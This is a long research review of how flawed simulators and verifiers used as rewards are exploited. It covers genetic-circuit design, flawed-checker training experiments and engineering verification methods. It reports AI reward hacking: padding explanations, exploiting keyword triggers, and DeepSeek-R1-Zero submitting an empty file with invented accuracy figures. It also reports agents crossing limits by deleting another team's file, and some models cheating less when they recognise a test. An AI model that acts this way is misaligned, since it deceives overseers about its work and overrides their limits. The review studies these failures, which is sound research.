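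Growth suffers because the simulator doesn't represent the load that a circuit puts on its cell. Shin and colleagues had run into this trade-off in the laboratory. While they were improving their gates, a stray mutation gave each cell five times as many copies of the circuit's DNA. The gates performed better, so they kept the mutation and designed circuits around it. These circuits gave the right outputs but slowed growth in some states, and during longer experiments the cells acquired mutations that broke the circuits. The researchers had to redesign the gates and start over.

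Park, Espah Borujeni and colleagues (2020), in *Precision design of stable genetic circuits*, reduced the load by putting circuits into the bacterium's own genome. The circuits then needed a quarter as much of the enzyme that reads genes and remained stable for weeks, but gates generally perform less well there. A simulator that scores only signal strength would therefore rank the less stable version higher.

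The overall correlation between two simulators can be a poor guide to regret. When Flynn compared how the cheap and growth simulators ranked the gates in each library, the yeast library had the highest rank correlation, 0.26, but also the highest average regret for growth. A search is affected mainly by how the simulators rank the best designs, and a correlation across all designs is weak evidence about those few. Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, found something similar in searches over molecules. They separately varied the overall correlation between approximate and accurate scores and the number of top-ten candidates the two shared. The advantage of one type of prediction model over another depended strongly on the number of shared candidates but hardly at all on the correlation.

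The exact figures apply only to the designs Flynn listed, which place each set of gates in one fixed order. Allowing every order would give 432,372 designs. When Flynn scored all orders in eight cells, regret stayed above zero in each, but its average fell from 0.48 to 0.26. In the worst of the 72 cells, where the cheap simulator had picked nearly the worst design for growth, regret fell from 0.999 to 0.123. There is therefore good evidence that regret exists, but its average over all possible circuits could be quite different from 0.369.

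Near-ties add to this uncertainty. In 49 of 120 cases (a larger set that also includes combined references), another design's score on the ranking simulator was within 0.2 percent of the winner's, before taking logarithms. Switching between such designs changed the normalized regret by a median of 0.126 and a maximum of 0.697. The measurements behind the simulator are hardly precise enough to justify choosing between these designs.

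Screening the gates more strictly reduces regret, but not always to zero. Flynn used the reference scores to calculate the best result that any rule for allowing or banning individual gates could achieve while keeping at least a quarter of the designs. Mean regret fell from 0.344 to 0.058, but regret remained positive in 30 of 52 cells. No real verifier could use such a rule, because finding it requires the scores that the cheap simulator is supposed to replace.

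### When the score goes back to the model

A search may never reach the simulator's top-ranked design. Among the invented circuits, a weak search that finds only B loses little growth, but a stronger one that finds A loses much more.

Flynn tested this with three Claude language models from 2025, without changing their weights. In iterative refinement, the model received the low-compute simulator's score for its circuit and revised it. Average normalized regret rose from 0.602 after one round to 0.742 after five. In an evolutionary search that also returned the score to the model, regret rose from 0.605 to 0.711 over four generations.

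In best-of-n sampling, the model gets no feedback. It writes *n* proposals, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With more samples, regret fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, going from 0.880 to 0.885. These runs didn't show the rise in regret seen with feedback, but they started near the ceiling, so they had much less room to get worse. They are weak evidence that best-of-n sampling is safe.

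Other tasks provide clearer evidence that it can do harm. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model answer school mathematics problems and used a learned reward model to choose among its answers. As the number of samples per problem grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, true quality can rise steadily with more samples, fall steadily, or change direction once, depending on how the errors in the score relate to quality.

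Feedback also did harm in earlier work. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one language model revise essays using ratings from another. The ratings improved while quality as judged by people stalled or declined, again without any change to the weights.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can return only designs the model wrote without seeing their scores, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the number of samples. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 proposals, eight samples include it 0.8 percent of the time and 512 samples include it 40 percent of the time. With feedback, by contrast, a model can reach the same design through small changes that each raise the score.

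Opus, the stronger model, found the cheap simulator's exact optimum in 86.4 percent of runs, compared with 60.0 percent for Haiku. But its normalized regret was 0.053 higher than Haiku's (95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.105), so the extra loss may be tiny. Flynn excluded the third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from this comparison because about 80 percent of its proposals were invalid, mostly from hitting a length limit.

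Flynn also used two classical optimizers to choose the gates, an evolutionary algorithm and REINFORCE (an early reinforcement learning algorithm). Across 16 setups, the designs they returned had between 0.79 and 3.25 times the growth regret of the cheap simulator's top design. The top design's regret is not an upper limit on a search's regret, because a circuit that scores nearly as high on the cheap simulator may grow even more slowly.

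### More optimization can also help

Flynn ruled out a simpler explanation for rising regret, that long searches produce strange circuits that do badly on any reference, in one matched comparison on a three-gate yeast circuit. The comparison changed only the reference and kept the language models' proposals and the selection by the cheap simulator's score the same.

When growth is the reference, the simulator's top-ranked design has a normalized regret of 0.771, and regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search continued. That same design is the best one when the reference is the measure of cell variation that ignores direction, and regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199 during the search. The search was moving toward the same design in both cases, so whether that helped depended on the reference. This is a convincing test, but it covers only one circuit and one library.

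### What to do with a limited budget

With unlimited computing time, a designer could use the reference for every evaluation. Flynn limited each optimizer to the equivalent of two seconds of computing time, enough for about 2,100 evaluations with the fast simulator, 970 growth evaluations or 32 evaluations of cell variation. The table gives the share of the avoidable regret that each method recovered. A value of 0 matches the fast simulator's top design, a negative value is worse than that design, and 1 matches the best design by the reference.

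| Reward | Yeast, growth | Yeast, cell variation | *E. coli*, growth | *E. coli*, cell variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator | 0.007 | −0.720 | −0.724 | 0.155 |
| Reference | 0.944 | −2.168 | 0.555 | 0.433 |
| Risk-averse | 0.152 | −3.499 | −1.978 | 0.063 |
| Learned correction | 0.770 | too expensive | −0.479 | too expensive |

Using only the reference worked well for growth, which takes little computing time to evaluate. For cell variation in yeast, it worked worse than using the faster simulator, because neither optimizer could get far from its starting point in 32 evaluations.

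Flynn also tried switching between the two simulators on the yeast library. With growth as the reference, starting with the cheap simulator and switching to the reference after a quarter of the budget recovered 0.890. Starting with the reference and switching to the cheap simulator halfway recovered only 0.169, presumably because the search then moved back toward slow-growing circuits.

**Risk-averse rewards** are meant to discourage designs whose score is uncertain. Flynn made eight copies of the cheap simulator with slightly different parameters. In the version in the table, Flynn rewarded each design by the average of its worst 5 percent of scores, which with eight copies is the lowest score. This did worse than the plain cheap simulator in three of the four cases. In a separate test on the full list of designs, risk-averse scores improved the choice in 61 of 608 cases, worsened it in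 137 and made no difference in the rest.

The method failed because disagreement among the copies was almost unrelated to how badly a design did on the reference (the median strength of the rank correlation was 0.094). All eight copies leave out growth, so they can agree closely on a circuit that would badly harm its cell. Randomizing a robot simulator's parameters has the same weakness when every setting shares an error. The conservative scores used with AlphaEvolve avoided this problem because they subtracted a proven bound on the error instead of an estimate based on disagreement.

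Pessimism can work when the warning signal does track the error. Yu and colleagues trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, where the reward model is also less reliable, so they subtracted the network's prediction error from the score. With 512 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. The same method might do little for the circuits, because a simulator that leaves out growth mispredicts ordinary designs too.

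A **learned correction** predicts the difference between the reference score and the cheap simulator's score from a limited number of reference evaluations (64 in the table). It helped greatly with growth in yeast and less in *E. coli*. For cell variation, the 64 evaluations alone would have taken four seconds, twice the budget.

The correction's accuracy also fell on the designs that matter most. Flynn measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. For cell variation, a correction trained on random designs had an R² between 0.52 and 0.97 on other random designs. When Flynn trained it on designs that the cheap simulator ranked lower and tested it on the top tenth, R² ranged from −1.33 to 0.70. On the designs that the optimizers returned, the median R² was 0.21 for cell variation and 0.74 for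 growth. For growth, two readily available features explained most of the gap.

*Janus* (2026) warns that accurate scores are scarce, so retraining the correction during the search would rely on a small sample biased toward whatever the search has already found. *Janus* instead has a language model write the low-compute scoring function from its knowledge of the problem and update it as accurate scores arrive.

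Re-scoring the top candidates was the best general method and also the simplest. It uses 34 percent of the budget for reference evaluations of the cheap simulator's top designs and keeps the best of them. Among the four invented designs, re-scoring the top two for growth would select B and reduce the normalized regret from 0.8 to 0.1, but it would miss C, which the cheap simulator ranks third.

Flynn tested this rule in 360 combinations of library, layout, reference and budget, and measured how far each method's regret exceeded that of the best method for that combination. The average excess was 0.016 for re-scoring, 0.034 for using only the reference and 0.305 for using only the cheap simulator. Re-scoring beat the cheap simulator in 330 combinations. Against the reference alone, it won 161, tied 37 and lost 162, so its lower average excess comes from avoiding large losses.

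The rule can work even if the fast simulator's score does not predict the reference. In that case, the best of the 32 top-ranked candidates is about as good as the best of 32 random designs, which on average is in the top 3 percent. Flynn chose the 34 percent share after seeing the results and had no other library to test it on, so another problem may need a different share.

A more elaborate rule used the rank correlation between the two simulators to select among re-scoring, using the reference alone and relying on the cheap simulator. In 63 of the 360 combinations, it converged on the wrong choice as data increased, which also suggests that overall correlation is the wrong thing to measure. Designers can instead estimate regret directly by scoring a random sample with both simulators. In Flynn's tests, a sample of ten designs underestimated normalized regret by 0.103 on average, and a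 sample of 800 by 0.008. Sampling only the designs that the cheap simulator ranks highest also underestimates regret, because it can miss better designs that the simulator ranks low.

### How far the results apply

Much of the regret comes from using the simulator to predict something it was never meant to predict. A score for signal strength can't be expected to identify the circuits whose host cells grow fastest. Classical error estimation wouldn't reveal this problem, because it checks how accurately a program solves its equations, and the equations don't include growth. The simplest repair is to change the reward, and Shin and colleagues suggest including a circuit's total demand on the cell in the design software's objective.

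Comparing the average-cell simulator with the cell-variation simulator is closer to a test of accuracy, since both score how well "on" and "off" are separated. The median regret of 0.195 in this comparison is probably a better indication of how much is lost by using a less accurate model of the same property, at least for these libraries.

Flynn calculated the references from measurements of individual gates, not whole circuits, and gate measurements only partly predict how complete circuits behave. In *Genetic circuit design automation* (2016), software that works this way designed 60 circuits for *E. coli*, of which 45 gave the right output in every state. Shin and colleagues built 20 small test circuits and found that adding the signals from two inputs explained 45 percent of the variation in output. Modeling how the inputs interfere with each other raised this to 76 percent.

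The growth reference is even less certain. Flynn multiplies the relative growth rates of the separate gates, which assumes their burdens are independent. *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks*, a study of standard DNA parts, couldn't test whether the burdens of single parts predict the burden of a device made from them. As for speed, only one of the five libraries has measured switching times, and Flynn used default values for the others.

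A typing error in the reference data can look like a fault in the simulator. A published table of cell measurements for one *E. coli* library has a misplaced decimal point. In a separate test on that library, correcting the decimal point lowered the regret for cell variation from 1.18 to 0.88 powers of ten, even though the simulator's choice stayed the same.

The language models in Flynn's study searched with fixed weights, so the results don't show whether training on the low-compute simulator's score would make a model propose slow-growing circuits from the start. *GenCircuit-RL* trained weights, but it used its own five-level reward and did not compare its results with these references.

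## Training experiments with deliberately flawed checkers

The language models that searched for genetic circuits had fixed weights, so those experiments don't show what a model learns when it is trained on a flawed score. To study this, researchers need a task in which a program can compute each submission's true score as well as the flawed one used for training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access rules, which determine whether an AI agent may use a tool.

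### An exact judge for explanations

Every request to use a tool has ten features, including the tool, the target domain, the user's role and any prior violations. An ordered list of rules allows or blocks the request. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can store the decision on each one. The language model being trained writes a short explanation that states the decision and cites the features responsible for it.

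The program can check these reasons exactly. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the values of the others. If every feature in the set is necessary for that, the set is a minimal sufficient reason. The exact score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason, with recall, the share of such a reason that the explanation cites:

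exact score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An explanation loses points if it is too long or states the wrong decision.

Suppose a decision depends on exactly three of the ten features. The table lists four invented explanations, each with its exact score and its scores from two flawed verifiers. One verifier rewards only recall, and the other checks only the stated decision.

| Explanation | Features cited | Exact score | Recall only | Decision only |
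|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The three that matter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | Two of the three | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | All three and five others | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 |
| D | Two that don't matter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Selection error

GRPO compares submissions within a group, so a verifier does harm mainly when it ranks them wrongly. Selection error measures this as the probability that the flawed verifier gives a higher score to the worse of two explanations whose true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error.

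The four explanations form six pairs. The recall-only verifier ranks C above B, which counts as one error, and ties A with C, which counts as half an error, so its selection error is 1.5/6 = 0.25. The decision-only verifier ties all six pairs and gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A verifier that subtracted 0.3 from every exact score would get every score wrong but have a selection error of zero.

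Arunkumar and colleagues also recorded the direction of the error. A verifier is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. They measured the error and its direction before training, on texts they had constructed to be faithful, incomplete, padded with irrelevant features, or wrong.

### Which flaws did damage

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of flawed verifier. In each step, the model wrote eight explanations, and the flawed verifier supplied the reward. The exact verifier scored the same explanations without affecting training. Before these runs, the model's true score was 0.731 on 96 cases from rule sets kept out of training.

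Two values in a table cell come from two runs. A step has no signal when all eight explanations earn the same reward.

| Verifier used for training | Selection error | Steps without signal | True score afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
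| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.043 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.308 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated rule list with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
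| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check led to the clearest hacking. Citing another feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model cited more features. The number per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the flawed verifier's score on the held-out cases was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. The explanations still got slightly shorter, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding. Rewarding only recall had the same effect.

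The decision-only verifier failed in a different way, giving the model almost nothing to learn from. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision from the start, so all eight usually received the same score.

The outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though the verifier scored the trained model as low as 0.458. Its scores were at the wrong level but mostly in the right order. The language-model judge was also harmless in its single run. The researchers had expected trouble because it initially gave the model 0.884 instead of 0.731, but a separate audit on the training rules had found little ranking error and that its scores were slightly too low on average.

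### How much worse optimistic errors are

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the true score after exact training minus the true score after flawed training. They fitted it with a simple formula:

damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps with a signal

The slope was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors hurt 2.3 times as steeply. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards a particular bad habit, such as padding, which the model can then strengthen, while a pessimistic verifier withholds reward from good work, which loses some of the training signal but doesn't steer the model toward any other behavior.

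The ratio doesn't mean that optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage in total. Misreading 30 percent of features left the model at 0.641, about as low as the sufficiency check did. Dividing damage by the selection errors in the table gives about 1.0 for the sufficiency check, 1.4 for recall, and 0.75 to 1.45 for the misreading verifiers, so on that measure there is no asymmetry. It appears once the formula counts only steps with a signal, because the padding verifiers did their damage in roughly half to two thirds of the steps. (The fit itself used selection errors from the audit on the training rules, which can differ somewhat from those in the table.)

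The ratio is also uncertain. The researchers fitted the formula after the 13 runs with flawed verifiers had finished, and the ratio's 95 percent interval is 1.7 to 7.3. When they repeated the work with different software and hardware and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.5. These results give some support for the direction of the asymmetry but don't establish its size.

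The amount of damage changed much more. The sufficiency check did an average of 0.218 in damage in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten repeat runs. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training didn't explain the difference, but the model's starting ability mattered. When the researchers gave Phi more supervised training first, which raised its initial score from 0.672 to 0.764, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. The more capable model was apparently better able to find and use the flaw.

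### From invented rules to real ones

All of this training used artificial rule sets. To see whether the habits carried over, Arunkumar and colleagues translated 14 public access policies into the same form and tested the trained models on five of them. The hacked model still padded its answers with irrelevant features. It cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of all the models.

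Its combined score was still the highest, at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. Real rule sets can have as few as three features, so citing almost all of them probably reduces precision less. The differences in combined score are within the margin of error, but anyone looking only at that score would have missed the hack.

Training directly on the real rules produced no clear result. The starting model already scored 0.759, and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The researchers trained no model above four billion parameters, so their experiment is good evidence about mechanisms but weak evidence about how much flawed checkers would damage a larger model.

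### Random and exploitable errors elsewhere

Other experiments also suggest that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the policy can reproduce the error. The strongest results in Gupta and Joshi's survey differ widely. In an experiment by Lv and others, a language model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.85 percent when all rewards were correct. Reversing 40 percent leaves a fifth of the average learning signal (1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2). Reversing half leaves none, and the model learned nothing at that rate.

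By contrast, one exploitable error can ruin a model. Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic verifier accept any answer containing the trigger word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The harm depended on the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the model used it before training.

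Natural flaws can have the same effect. In an experiment by Zhao and others, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and 94.26 percent of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But the effect of a systematic error can also stay small. Incomplete unit tests raised one model's training reward by 8.37 points and left its accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The amount of falsely rewarded code didn't grow over 800 steps.

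Random noise can also cause collapse, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B when 30 percent of rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Results differ on whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. At the same average signal, Rad and others got a score of 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a correct verifier. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Mitsuhashi and others that found false negatives more damaging.

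Occasional correct rewards may not fix the problem. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct verifier on every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train mostly on a fast simulator and only occasionally on an accurate one, though a keyword trigger is a much cruder flaw than most simulators have.

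### Hacking that models were slow to learn

Models don't always exploit a flaw in a checker, even when doing so would earn reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with verifiers open to 26 kinds of exploit. A separate, secure verifier detects programs that pass the flawed one without solving the problem. The problem descriptions contain hints from which a model can in principle work out each exploit.

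The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed tests missed.

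EleutherAI then trained models on 371 examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

This difference matters for the wider literature, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Qwen models are not always resistant, though. Khalifa and others first trained six models to imitate worked solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

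### Sibling models with and without reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a general tendency. It tests 13 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models can solve the tasks honestly, but shortcuts are also available. In one task, an agent must train a prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks the submission, saw that the script never loads the prediction model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

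DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of evaluations (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four groups of tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the whole later stage of training differed, so parts of it other than reinforcement learning could have contributed to the gap.

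These results are compatible with EleutherAI's. EleutherAI measured whether fairly small models pick up particular exploits during limited training runs. R1-Zero went through a developer's full training, and Thaman measured its behavior on tasks it hadn't trained on. Habits that take a long time to form might appear only in a test like Thaman's.

The rates also rose on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

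### What current frontier models do

The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic now have low cheating rates on some tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that these models cheat far less than others. The matching figures are in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

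According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

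| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Being new isn't enough to explain a low rate, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen also came out in November 2026. The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) uses a different set of scenarios and reports rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5, which Gray Swan scores equally. In one scenario, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent but barely affected its predecessor's.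 peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but the results raise the possibility that some low rates partly reflect models recognizing a test.

Tests of hacking skills give much higher figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of the passes. The models often cheated by looking up published solutions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks. The problem seems rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions.

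Part of the variation comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test its ability, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When the task defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used a chess program in none of five attempts.

A clear instruction can work in the chess game because the model knows which move is off limits. A model designing a bracket may not know which of the bracket's features the simulator scores too highly, so it can exploit an error while following every instruction. An optimizer inside a program the model writes can also exploit the error. Low rates of exploitation in these agent tests are therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit numerical error.

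### What carries over to simulators

Most of the flaws in these experiments have a discrete trigger, such as whether an answer contains the word "python". Training can't reinforce the trigger until the model happens to produce it.

Simulator error is often continuous. In the steel plate with tiny holes, each additional hole adds a little to the false score, so training can reinforce the exploit without a rare discovery. In Egashira and colleagues' product of reward and initial frequency, a keyword has a large reward but a low initial frequency, whereas simulator error may add a tiny reward to nearly every submission.

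GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When that deviation is 10, a false gain of 0.1 raises a submission's advantage by only about 0.01, and real differences in quality dominate. Once the policy has improved and the deviation is only 0.2, the same gain adds about 0.5. A simulator error could therefore have no noticeable effect early in training and become important later, even if the simulator stays the same. This is an inference from GRPO's formula, and the experiments with discrete flaws don't test it.

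Among the trained flaws, padding is the closest analogue to simulator exploitation, because the model could add features one at a time without ever losing reward. But the reward for padding was capped, so once every explanation in a group earned the maximum, training no longer encouraged more of it. A docking score or a computed stiffness may have no maximum that the model can reach, so similar drift could continue for longer.

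The findings on harmless flaws apply well to numerical simulators. If a simulator overestimates every bracket's stiffness by 15 percent, the designs keep the same ranking, and comparing scores within a group cancels the error. A fixed pass mark would still give wrong results, because brackets that are slightly too flexible would pass.

Selection error can also be measured for a simulator if a more accurate one can score a sample of designs. For Flynn's four invented genetic circuits, the fast simulator ranks three of the six pairs wrongly when growth is the reference and one of six when cell variation is, giving selection errors of 0.50 and 0.17. The normalized regrets were 0.8 and 0.1, so the two measures agree here. But selection error averages over all pairs, much like the rank correlations that Flynn found unreliable for predicting which design a search would pick.

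Whether an audit detects a flaw in advance also depends on its test cases. Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the padding flaw in advance because their audit included padded explanations. An audit of the plate simulator that used only plates with large holes would find a low selection error and miss the exploit.

The average direction of a simulator's error can also mislead. A simulator that underrates ordinary plates by 5 percent and overrates perforated ones by 20 percent is pessimistic on average if perforated plates are rare, yet it rewards perforating a plate even when that doesn't improve it. Conservative scores like those in the AlphaEvolve work avoid this problem.

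## Testing a simulator-based reward with verification and validation methods

Engineers were verifying and validating simulators long before anyone used one as a reward. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Verification consists of code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes separate standards for solid mechanics, fluid dynamics and medical devices, and NASA has a general standard. These methods would catch many of the exploits in the earlier cases, but they are meant for engineers who want the right answer, and a policy can get a higher reward from a wrong one.

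### Code verification with manufactured solutions

Most realistic problems have no known exact solution to test a program against. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester instead chooses a formula for the solution, puts it into the equation and works out which problem it solves.

Take a metal rod of length 1 that receives heat along its length while both ends stay at temperature 0. In suitable units, its steady temperature T satisfies

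−T″ = heat supplied at each point

The tester chooses T = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Its second derivative is −π² sin(πx), so the heat supplied must be π² sin(πx). The tester gives the solver this heat supply and compares the solver's output with the sine curve on finer and finer grids.

In *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, Roy (2004) recommends judging a simulator by its order of accuracy, the rate at which its error shrinks as the grid spacing decreases. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter with a second-order method, but only to half with a first-order method.

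observed order = ln(coarse-grid error / fine-grid error) / ln(coarse spacing / fine spacing)

The table gives the calculated error at the middle of the rod for a standard second-order solver, and for the same solver when it places the right-hand end one cell too far out. One of the RLVP-trained language models wrote a Darcy flow program with a similar mistake.

| Spacing | Error, correct solver | Error, misplaced end |
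|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83% | 15.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.21% | 7.7% |
| 0.025 | 0.05% | 3.9% |
| Observed order | 2.0 | 1.0 |

On the finest grid, the faulty solver would pass a check with a 5 percent tolerance, but it fails the order test because its error halves with each grid refinement instead of falling to a quarter. The test can be very sensitive. Roache reports that an error in a single corner cell made a commercial groundwater program converge at first order.

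A program can pass a test of its convergence rate and still be easy to exploit. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers exploited the explicit Euler method by twitching, yet halving that method's time step halves its error, as theory predicts for a first-order method. Four-node elements also converge at the proper rate on smooth problems, but optimizers exploit them with checkerboard patterns, where the material jumps from solid to empty at every cell boundary.

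Manufactured solutions also leave some code untested. Roy advises testers to choose smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, and Roache lists mistakes that an incomplete test can miss, including those involving unusual combinations of options and conditional statements that behave differently in some range of inputs. An engineer may never use inputs in that range, but training may lead a policy to them, just as evolution led soft robots to exploit the rule that gave small bodies longer time steps.

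Roache doesn't count a division by zero as a failure of code verification, because the user can see that something went wrong. A reward program has no such user, so it must turn every crash into a failing score. Otherwise the collapsing bookshelf can pass with a deflection of zero.

### Solution verification and the grid convergence index

A verified program can still be inaccurate on a new design, so solution verification has to be repeated. According to NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), it takes place each time someone uses the model.

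The usual method is to run the same design on several grids. If the spacing h is small enough, the result is approximately the exact value plus C × h^p, where p is the order. That leaves three unknowns, which three grids can determine. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids, and let r be the ratio between one spacing and the next. The order is

p = ln((f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)) / ln r

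Richardson extrapolation then estimates the result at zero spacing:

extrapolated value = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1)

The grid convergence index (GCI) turns the size of that correction into an error band, as a share of the fine-grid result:

GCI = safety factor × |(f₁ − f₂) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

Roache proposed the index in *Perspective* in 1994 and now recommends a safety factor of 1.25 for careful studies with three or more grids, and 3 for studies with only two. A factor of 1 would be like quoting a measurement with an error band that has a 50 percent chance of containing the true value.

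The table applies the formulas to two invented designs. Higher scores are better, and each grid has half the spacing of the one before.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Medium grid | 1.12 | 1.095 |
| Fine grid | 1.04 | 1.09375 |
| Observed order | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Extrapolated value | 0.976 | 1.093 |
| GCI | 7.7% | 0.05% |

The coarse grid ranks A well ahead of B, but extrapolation reverses the order. A policy trained on coarse-grid scores would learn to produce designs like A. Two grids would have been enough to detect the reversal in this case, because the coarse and medium results extrapolate to 1.06 for A and 1.093 for B, assuming second-order convergence.

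The index alone doesn't prove that B is better, because A's band runs from 0.96 to 1.12. A cautious reward could be the bottom of each band, which is 0.96 for A and 1.093 for B. Unlike AlphaEvolve's conservative scores, this reward could still be too high, because the GCI is only an estimate.

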